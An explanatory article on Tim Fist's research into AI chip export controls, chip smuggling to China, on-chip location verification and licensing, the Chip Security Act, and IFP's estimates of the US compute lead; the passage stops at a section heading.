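# Tim Fist's research on AI chips, export controls and data centers

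## Tim Fist's work and the idea of governing AI through chips

Tim Fist is an Australian engineer and policy researcher who studies how governments can use AI chips to influence the development of AI. He directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, and is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank also in Washington. His reports, nearly all co-written, cover which chips American companies should sell to China, how to stop smugglers from getting the rest into China, what security features chips should have, and how the United States can build large data centers quickly.

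Fist came to policy from industry. He has degrees in aerospace engineering and political science from Monash University, according to *AI Governance*, a page about the mentors of MATS, a research training program. He later worked as a senior machine learning engineer at Eliiza, an AI software company, then as head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, and then as a fellow at CNAS, according to IFP's profile *Tim Fist*. A biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also titled *Tim Fist*, adds that he is working on a doctorate at Oxford on the security of AI chips. He was still at IFP in August 2026, when his newest report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), written with Khan and colleagues, came out.

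### Compute, chips and the first export controls

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training produces a model, and inference is running that model, for instance to answer a question. Both happen mostly on specialized chips in data centers. CNAS (2026) noted in May that American AI companies cannot buy enough of these chips.

Engineers measure a chip's processing power in FLOP/s, the number of calculations it can do per second, and the size of a training run in total operations. In 2023 the Biden administration's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days, so a developer would need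 about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw more than 22 megawatts.

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number, as in a 16-bit format, and newer chips go down to 4 bits with FP4. Performance also depends on memory speed. During inference, a chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word or fragment of a word, and the processor is often idle until the data arrives. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but reads from memory about 40 percent faster, an improvement that doesn't show up in a comparison of FLOP/s. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold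 in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

HBM is also hard to get. A March 2026 IFP report found that every leading American AI chip competes with the H200 for at least one of three inputs: advanced logic wafers, HBM, and the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory.

Three generations of Nvidia chips come up often in Fist's work. Hopper, from 2022, includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026.

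The American export controls that Fist writes about date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Export controls are rules that require a government license to sell listed goods abroad. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the chip before Hopper, met both conditions. It ran at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

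Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links, so it could be sold freely to China. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for link speed. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has much less processing power but very fast memory, making it well suited to inference. Export rules like these set numerical limits, so companies can design chips that fall just below them.

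The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to let a version of Blackwell go to China, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), but in December it chose to allow exports of the H200. A Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent...* (2026), defended that decision, arguing that AI progress had plateaued and that strict controls could shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Progress did not plateau. In August, the 2026 IFP report cited measurements in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The potential loss of that market is still a real cost of the controls, though, whether or not AI progress slows.

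### What control over compute can do

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper, is the fullest statement of the theory behind this kind of policy. It defines compute governance as the use of computing power as a lever on AI policy. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists the paper's nineteen authors in *What role can "compute" play in AI governance?* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Fist is not one of the nineteen, but his work fits their scheme well.

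Heim, Anderljung and two co-authors summarize the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, on the website of GovAI, a research organization. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply a physical object, and anyone can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is also very narrow. Only a handful of companies design the chips, manufacture them or make the manufacturing equipment, and some steps depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Compute has also mattered a great deal to AI development. Developers of notable AI systems increased the amount they used for training by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

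In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a blog version of their August report, Fist, Khan and their IFP colleagues draw the same contrast. They call AI chips America's "asymmetric advantage" because policy can durably affect who gets chips, but not who gets algorithms and training data.

Heim and colleagues describe three ways a government can use compute to govern AI. The first is to gain visibility, which means knowing who is using large amounts of compute and for what. A government could require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check the identity of their biggest customers. A cloud company can also learn something from a customer's pattern of use without reading the customer's data. For example, a cluster that serves a model to the public needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster used for training usually reads data stored on site.

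Allocation means directing compute toward some people or projects and away from others, for example by subsidizing academic researchers or refusing to sell chips to a rival country. The paper also raises the possibility of a large public reserve of compute, which a government could release or hold back to adjust the pace of AI progress.

The third function, enforcement, covers responses to broken rules. One idea in the paper is a chip that can form fast connections with only a small number of other chips. Buyers could use such chips for ordinary work but could not link thousands of them for one huge training run. No such chips existed when the paper was written. A more speculative idea would use cryptography to divide the "start switch" for a risky training run among several parties, much as a nuclear weapon needs authorization codes.

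The authors acknowledge that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study, and they tell readers to be suspicious of a paper with several co-authors at OpenAI. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. Closer monitoring can leak private or commercial information, and whoever controls the compute can abuse that control. The authors would therefore leave small-scale computing alone and have governments review their thresholds regularly.

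The hardest problem for the approach is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The August 2026 IFP report suggests that the gain may be at least tenfold per year. At that rate, a task that needs the 32,000 chips of the earlier example would need 3,200 after one year and 320 after two. No government would overlook the first cluster, but 320 chips fit into forty servers. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as more compute keeps producing better models. This is a good answer if the aim is to keep one country ahead of another, but a much weaker one if the worry is a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level takes less compute every year. Fist and his co-authors accept the point. They expect risky capabilities to spread widely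 in the end, and they value the American lead partly for the time it gives to prepare.

Another difficulty is that a customer abroad who can't buy a chip can still rent one. According to the IFP report, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, through a cloud service in Thailand.

### Fist's reports

The export-control reports are about allocation, and so is the Compute in America series, which covers how to get more computing power built in the United States. The work on smuggling is mostly about visibility, since officials can't enforce an export rule if they don't know where the chips are. The proposals for on-chip mechanisms, secure features that help verify or enforce rules about a chip's use, come closest to enforcement.

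| Date | Report | Authors | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* | Fist and Erich Grunewald, for CNAS | Visibility |
| January 2024 | *Secure, Governable Chips* | Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, for CNAS | Enforcement |
| October 2024 | *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* | Fist and Arnab Datta, for IFP | Allocation |
| February 2025 | *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook* | Datta and Fist, for IFP | Allocation |
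| April 2025 | *The H20 Problem* | IFP, with Fist as an author | Allocation |
| June 2025 | *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* | Grunewald and Fist, for CNAS | Visibility |
| October 2025 | *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* | IFP, with Fist as an author | Allocation |
| December 2025 | *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* | IFP, with Fist as an author | Allocation |
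| March 2026 | *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* | IFP, with Fist as an author | Allocation |
| August 2026 | *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* | Fist, Saif Khan, Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman, for IFP | All three |

The August 2026 report brings this earlier work together around the idea of "pacing" AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to do this, as companies hand more of their research to AI. Fist and his co-authors think the risks are serious enough to justify preparation, though they aren't sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. Several of their 23 recommendations repeat earlier proposals, such as tighter chip controls, location checks on exported chips and faster construction of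 data centers. The report puts new emphasis on verification, the technology that could let companies or countries check what a rival's chips are doing without seeing its secrets. They think an agreement to limit only the most dangerous research would achieve little if nobody could tell that research apart from ordinary use.

IFP has kept publishing on the same subjects. Its list of reports includes *A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from June 2026, and *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, from October, but shows no authors for either.

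Fist's team also runs The Launch Sequence, a program of projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. The program dates to August 2025, according to IFP's *Emerging Technology* page. Its first proposals included one for protecting AI models from theft by foreign governments and one for building verification into AI hardware. IFP opened a rolling call for more proposals in January 2026.

### Mentoring in MATS

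Fist has also tried to draw new researchers to the technical side of these questions by mentoring in MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. Its summer 2026 round lasted twelve weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

MATS's description of Fist's stream, written while the 2023 executive order was in force, lists five projects. The central one is a classifier that would infer what a customer is doing on a large cluster from the limited information a cloud company has. It would sort each job into one of four classes: pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), inference, or something other than deep learning. Two follow-up projects are about keeping the classifier accurate as hardware and algorithms change, and making it work when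 a customer adds noise to disguise a job.

Another project deals with what Fist calls "compute structuring". The name comes from banking, where people avoided scrutiny by splitting large transactions into several that each fell below the reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each with a different cloud company, and pass the partly trained model from one to the next. It could also run the parts at the same time in several places and have them exchange updates. Fist suggests that cloud companies report every job above a certain speed, whatever its total size, so that an official can add up the pieces and detect the first method. To prevent the second, he suggests limiting how fast a cluster can communicate with the outside, which would make the method too inefficient to be worthwhile. The fifth project is to design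 an identity for each chip that nobody can fake, partly to help track smuggled chips.

MATS's profile *Timothy Fist* lists no scholars or papers from the stream, so it is hard to say what came of it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting rule that the first project was meant to support. The technical problem remained, and the August 2026 IFP report proposes a prize for classifying workloads from measurements such as a data center's power draw. The report estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification of any kind.

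## Building controls into chips: smuggling, operating licenses and location checks

Once an AI chip has left the United States, American officials have no reliable way to know where it ends up. BIS can refuse a license for a sale to China, but a buyer in a third country can send the chips on to China, and BIS has few people to look for them. Fist and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have twice estimated how many chips reach China this way. Fist has also worked with other colleagues on security features built into the chips that would help with enforcement.

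### The scale of smuggling

The first estimate was a forecast in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), where Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. They expected the trade to grow because the export rules set a fixed performance limit while chips sold elsewhere kept improving. A concerted effort might bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. They wrote that the number would ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what one AI company needs to train a leading model.

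Fist and Grunewald's main proposal was a registry of exported chips, combined with random inspections. BIS would record who owned each chip, pick some at random every two weeks, and ask the owners to produce them at short notice, possibly by mailing them to a nearby American commercial office. Inspectors could detect smuggling by checking a small sample. Suppose 10,000 of a million exported chips have gone to China. Each random pick then has a 1 percent chance of landing on a missing chip, so about 229 picks would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one (0.99²²⁹ ≈ 0.1). Running the test twice a year would take about 460 inspections, and Fist and Grunewald put the cost of a full program at $10 million to $12 million a year.

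The method is much worse at detecting smaller diversions. If only 1,000 chips were missing, 229 inspections would fail to find any of them about 80 percent of the time, and 1,000 is more than Fist and Grunewald wanted to allow. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which proposed the registry and inspections to BIS, also points out that developers can train some specialized systems with only tens to hundreds of chips, whereas a leading general-purpose model needs thousands or more.

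Smuggling had grown a great deal by the time of Grunewald and Fist's second paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their earlier forecast had given even odds of more than 12,500. The 2025 paper drew on press investigations, including one into a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s that reached China through Malaysia. It also drew on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips, some of them probably fake.

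Nobody had counted the smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist estimated the number with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range and records the spread of the totals. The model covers two smuggling routes. In the first, between 38 and 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in major use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

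The estimate for the first route depends mainly on how many chips a typical vendor sells, and the evidence on this is thin. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year. With the same 75 vendors, the total would be 15,000 at the bottom of the range for monthly sales and 900,000 at the top. The average from news reports was about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range, but Grunewald and Fist went higher because some reported deals were for thousands of chips. They also admit that they modeled how smuggling could succeed more than how it could fail. In one passage, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, which is a firmer claim than their range supports.

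In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the diversion of chips to China as indisputable but its exact volume as still unknown. This is a large gap for policy. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. IFP's later forecasts of the American lead also depend on an assumed level of smuggling.

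BIS was badly outmatched by smugglers. It spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while three reported smuggling cases alone probably earned the smugglers about $140 million. One American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist wanted Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties. They asked chip companies to vet customers more carefully and intelligence agencies to map the smuggling networks. They also proposed a lighter version of the earlier registry, a requirement to notify BIS about foreign transfers of more than 100 controlled chips. They no longer relied on physical inspections, which they thought smugglers could fool too easily, and instead wanted chip designers to add a feature that lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is.

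### From firmware checks to operating licenses

Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers had already proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance AI chip for data centers would have a hardened security module that checked the chip's software and, where the rules required one, its license. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

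The module first checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. A manufacturer can sign genuine firmware with a secret cryptographic key, which allows the module to recognize an altered copy. The module also checks that the firmware is up to date, because an owner could otherwise keep an old version with a known weakness.

A chip with trustworthy firmware can then perform remote attestation. It sends a remote party a signed statement about itself and the software it is running, and that party can check the signature. Part of this happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps the user's data private and prevents the user from falsifying the statement. For example, an AI developer could use this to prove how much computation a training run took without handing over the model or the data.

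The final element is the operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If nobody renews it, the chip stops working. Aarne, Fist and Withers meant this for chips acquired in violation of an export agreement and for users who refuse a legally required check.

Attestation is a form of verification. If it shows that something is wrong, an official still has to respond, for example by fining the exporter or stopping further sales. The license is a form of enforcement that takes effect without an official having to act, even in a country where American officials have no power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides hardware mechanisms in much the same way. Most of the serious objections to these proposals are about enforcement.

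Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use it to block unauthorized apps, Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and some video games use it to prevent cheating. Nvidia's data center chips already check their firmware and have trusted execution environments. But this kind of commercial security mostly protects an owner from outsiders. In export control, the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time and money. Nvidia has said the security features of its Hopper chips are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

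How much protection a chip needs depends on who has it. Aarne, Fist and Withers consider three settings, which they call minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the first, users have little wish to defeat the mechanism. A covert adversary would like to defeat it but doesn't want to get caught, so it may be enough to inspect chips occasionally and make them tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves a permanent trace. An open adversary doesn't care about getting caught, so inspections don't help and the chip has to resist the attack by itself. Chips already smuggled into China are in the openly adversarial setting, the hardest of the three, because BIS can do very little investigating there.

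Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years of serious work to build all this, and that the physical protection would be the hardest part. Early versions could arrive sooner. A firmware update could add a simple operating license to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, while engineers worked on stronger protection for later generations.

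To get companies to do the work, they suggested "advance export market commitments", modeled on the contracts in which governments guarantee a market for a new vaccine. The Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets to any company that built in specified features. It could promise to stop refusing nearly all sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to more countries. rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips* describes a similar scheme that BIS could run under its existing authority, with tighter restrictions on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse than on chips with security features. Such offers cost the government almost nothing, but they work only if companies expect the promises to last for years. American rules on selling chips to China have changed almost every year since 2022, and companies have less reason to earn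 access to a market that the government may open anyway.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is the closest of these mechanisms to use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, recommends it as a measure policymakers could adopt immediately, while most of the other ideas need more research.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends a short message, or ping, to the chip. The chip signs it with its own cryptographic key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers 300 kilometers a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about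 two-thirds of that speed and network equipment adds further delay.

If the server is in Singapore, a circle of 1,500 kilometers around it doesn't reach the Chinese mainland, so the chip cannot be there. The same result from a server in Taipei would prove little, because the circle would include much of eastern China. To rule out the mainland from Taipei, the round trip would have to take about a millisecond or less. The system therefore needs many servers in well-chosen places.

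A slow reply, though, doesn't show that a chip is far away, since a congested network can delay it. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off. A failed check is therefore only a reason to investigate. It's useful only if somebody has a record of which chips should reply, so location checks need something like the registry from 2023. The test locates whatever device holds the chip's key, so it is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

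The test also doesn't show who is using a chip. If Moonshot AI trained its model on Blackwell chips in Thailand, as the White House has asserted, those chips would have passed every location check. Closing that gap would require rules for cloud companies or a way to verify what a chip is used for.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also describe how location checks could support a license. Under what they call offline licensing, a license covers a set amount of computation or a set period, after which the chip slows down or stops. The issuer could require proof of location before renewing the license. A smuggled chip would then lose most of its value unless the buyer could defeat the license.

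They cite an estimate that a software-only version would take less than $1 million to implement. CSET's three researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, are more cautious. They call the cost of a working system feasible but "non-trivial", and think the debate has neglected the system's significant shortcomings. The two judgments are compatible, because someone also has to run the servers, keep track of owners and follow up on missing chips once the software is written. Even so, the CSET researchers conclude that pings, with physical inspections to investigate leads, are the best method available and would help BIS find smugglers and raise their costs. They want a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

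### Objections to on-chip controls

The Clipper chip is a good precedent for people who distrust government mechanisms in hardware. The National Security Agency presented it in the 1990s as a way to make communications more secure, but it had security flaws and a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri use it as an example of what to avoid.

Any part that can stop a chip is an attractive target. An attacker who gained control of a licensing system might be able to disable data centers in many countries, including the United States. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri reply that they do not advocate a remote switch that can be used at will. A license would run for a predictable time or amount of work, and issuing one could require the agreement of several parties, including both governments and companies. Compulsory updates would also close known security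 holes faster. These are real safeguards, but an issuer can still shut down a data center by withholding renewals, though more slowly than with a remote switch. Location checks carry much less of this risk, because the chip only has to sign a reply.

The worry about state power is harder to answer with engineering. Aarne, Fist and Withers would limit the mechanisms mainly to data center chips and rule out secret monitoring of users. Yet they count it as an advantage that officials could install the features now and decide later how to use them. A critic can reasonably object that a module Congress requires because of smuggling could later enforce a very different rule. Requiring several parties to approve a license would make this harder, as long as one government can't compel all of them.

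Foreign customers may also prefer chips that Washington cannot track or switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Fist and his co-authors answer that blanket export controls also drive customers away, because they give foreign companies a reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. This argument is persuasive for a country like Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, where the alternative to chips with location checks may be tighter limits on buying any chips. It is less persuasive for a country that can already buy freely, which would accept a new condition and get nothing in return.

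Another complaint is that discussing on-chip controls draws attention away from simpler remedies. *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns in its subtitle that the discussion "risks distracting from solving policy issues", and it notes that recent attempts to broaden the idea of a trusted chip still lack a clear definition. Grunewald and Fist did not neglect simpler remedies, since five of their six recommendations from 2025 had nothing to do with new chip features. However, Congress has taken most interest in the sixth, which did involve such features.

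### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. Grunewald and Fist wrote the following month that the bill would require location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would then have to tell BIS whenever location checks no longer confirmed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the main passages. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, defined to include periodic audits at the buyer's site. Pings are only one option, so the department could carry out the law without any new feature in the chips. The quoted passages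 call for verification but do not mention an operating license. Rehman's main complaint is that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman is right about this, and Fist and Grunewald had built their 2023 proposal around random selection and short notice.

Also in March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since recalled Nvidia's own representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing,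 and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, the CSET researchers also judged pings to be feasible, and the 2024 primer suggested that Nvidia's attestation software might already contain the core function. Tracking is untested on this scale but probably feasible.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other export-control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Opponents wanted the chip measures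 kept out. In a column of 17 November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to pass the defense bill without harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

The opponents appear to have lost. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The best known of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was among the three bills under consideration in November. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so it was unclear how much choice the Commerce Department would have between pings and audits, or how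 long it would have to decide.

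## Selling AI chips to China: how IFP estimates the American lead

Smuggling matters less if Chinese companies can buy the same chips legally, and since early 2025 the US government has changed several times which chips they can buy. Fist and his IFP colleagues have argued against most of these sales. They think a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese AI, and that Chinese companies can't make enough chips to end it. If so, American chips add to China's total rather than replace chips that Huawei would otherwise have made.

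In *The H20 Problem*, from April 2025, IFP argued that BIS should limit the memory speed of chips sold to China as well as their processing power. The H20 fell below the limits on processing power but was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference. Developers had also begun to use inference heavily while making models, for example to produce training data. According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock. IFP argued that the order was probably illegal already, because the rules barred H20s from Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay under that size, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers.

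Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the government had told it the H20 exports broke this rule. But by October the administration had approved limited H20 sales, Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the chip, and President Trump had suggested selling China a weakened Blackwell. The likely candidate was the B30A, which would have half the processor silicon and half the memory of Nvidia's B300, at about half the price.

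### What China can make for itself

Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Fist make the argument most fully in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). They point out that China has most of what AI needs other than chips. It trains more scientists and engineers than the United States, has far more electricity generating capacity and can use the same public data. Its technology companies repeatedly name chips as their main bottleneck.

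An AI chip needs a processor die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China has trouble making either. In 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies, adjusted for quality. Chinese factories also produce a larger share of defective dies. If 12.5 percent of Huawei's dies work and 60 percent of Nvidia's do, the gap grows to about 175 times. Memory was even scarcer. China's planned HBM output for 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which together have the processing power of 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

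Adamson and colleagues nevertheless expected China to produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s in 2026. That is three times as many as China's own memory output would allow, so Huawei would presumably have to use the Korean memory it stockpiled before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart had contained foreign memory and a processor die from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

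### Counting a year's chips

The B30A report uses B300-equivalents, the number of B300s with the same processing performance. American companies would produce 6.89 million of these in 2026. If none went to China, the US would get 75 percent, or 5.17 million, and its partners the rest. The US total would be 31 times China's 167,000, a ratio IFP calls the American compute advantage.

Now suppose *x* million B300-equivalents reach China, through sales or smuggling. If chipmakers can't increase production, those chips come out of everyone else's supply, and the American lead is

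0.75 × (6.89 − *x*) ÷ (0.167 + *x*).

If production can grow to meet the extra demand, the US still gets its 5.17 million and only the denominator changes. For smuggling, the authors set *x* at 4 percent of American production, a figure they derived from Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024. With fixed supply, the lead falls to 11.2.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | B300-equivalents | US lead if supply can grow | US lead if supply is fixed |
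|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only (4% of US production) | 0.28 million | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned chips | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned chips | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned chips | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

China supplied 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent is a guess at how much Chinese companies might buy if they stockpiled chips the way they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. The scenario in the last row also requires Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips, to sell them to China or build large data centers there.

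For the last row with growing supply, the report's text gives China's purchases as 31 percent of the planned chips, which appears to be a slip for 45 percent. Purchases of 31 percent would leave the US with a lead of 2.2, not 1.6. If China bought 45 percent and American supply stayed the same, China would have 31 percent of the final market.

The figure of 31 is uncertain because it depends on a small number that is hard to forecast, the output of Chinese chip companies. The authors averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50 percent for other Chinese companies. With the lower forecast the lead would be 56, and with the higher one 22. If Nvidia sells to China on a large scale, Huawei's output has little effect on the lead. In the 26 percent case, the lead is 4.2 with the lower forecast and 3.8 with the higher one. The lead then depends mainly on how many chips China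 buys, for which the authors had only rough historical parallels.

The ratio also covers only chips produced in one year. The same report estimates the existing American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one. If the US doubled its stock in a year while China added chips at one thirty-first of the American rate, the overall lead would rise to about 8.6 to one. A single year of heavy sales would likewise reduce the overall lead by less than the table suggests.

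### The H200 and the choice of number format

The administration turned down the B30A in November 2025 and began considering the older H200. Six weeks after the B30A report, the same four authors repeated the analysis in IFP's Hopper report. They found that matching an American training cluster would cost a Chinese company about 50 percent more with H200s, compared with 20 percent more with B30As.

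One B300 server does as many FP8 calculations as 2.25 H200 servers. Going by cloud rental prices, those H200 servers cost 1.23 times as much as the B300 server. They also need 2.25 times the networking and 1.52 times the energy. Servers account for 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. IFP therefore estimates that an equivalent H200 cluster costs 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52, or about 1.45, times as much as the B300 cluster.

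This holds only while American developers train in FP8. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4, a format that Hopper chips such as the H200 don't support. If developers learned to train entirely in FP4, the H200 cluster would cost four to five times as much as its American equivalent. In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that anyone was doing this on a large scale.

The choice of format also explains why the lead without exports or smuggling changed from 31 to a range of 21 to 49. The B30A report used BIS's measure, speed times number of bits, on which a B300 scores 60,000 in FP4 and 40,000 in FP8. Chinese chips get no such boost from FP4, so counting in FP8 cuts the lead from 31 to 21. The lead reaches 49 if 70 percent of new American compute can use 4-bit formats and therefore counts three times.

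The body of the report estimates that with unrestricted H200 exports, the American lead would be between 4.0 and 1.3 in FP8, or between 6.7 and 2.1 if American companies made full use of FP4. The summary gives a single range of 6.7 to 1.2, and the report does not explain the difference between 1.2 and 1.3.

IFP estimates that Blackwell's inference performance for the price is about 1.7 times that of the H200. Nvidia had advertised a 30-fold performance advantage, which would have made H200 sales look harmless, but IFP divided that figure by 2 for the use of FP4, by 3.5 for better networking and by 2.5 for Blackwell's higher price. The networking adjustment favors the H200, because it assumes that Chinese companies could link the chips in larger groups than Nvidia's current products allow. Industry experts told IFP that without these larger groups, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective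 on typical large models.

### When a sale to China costs an American customer

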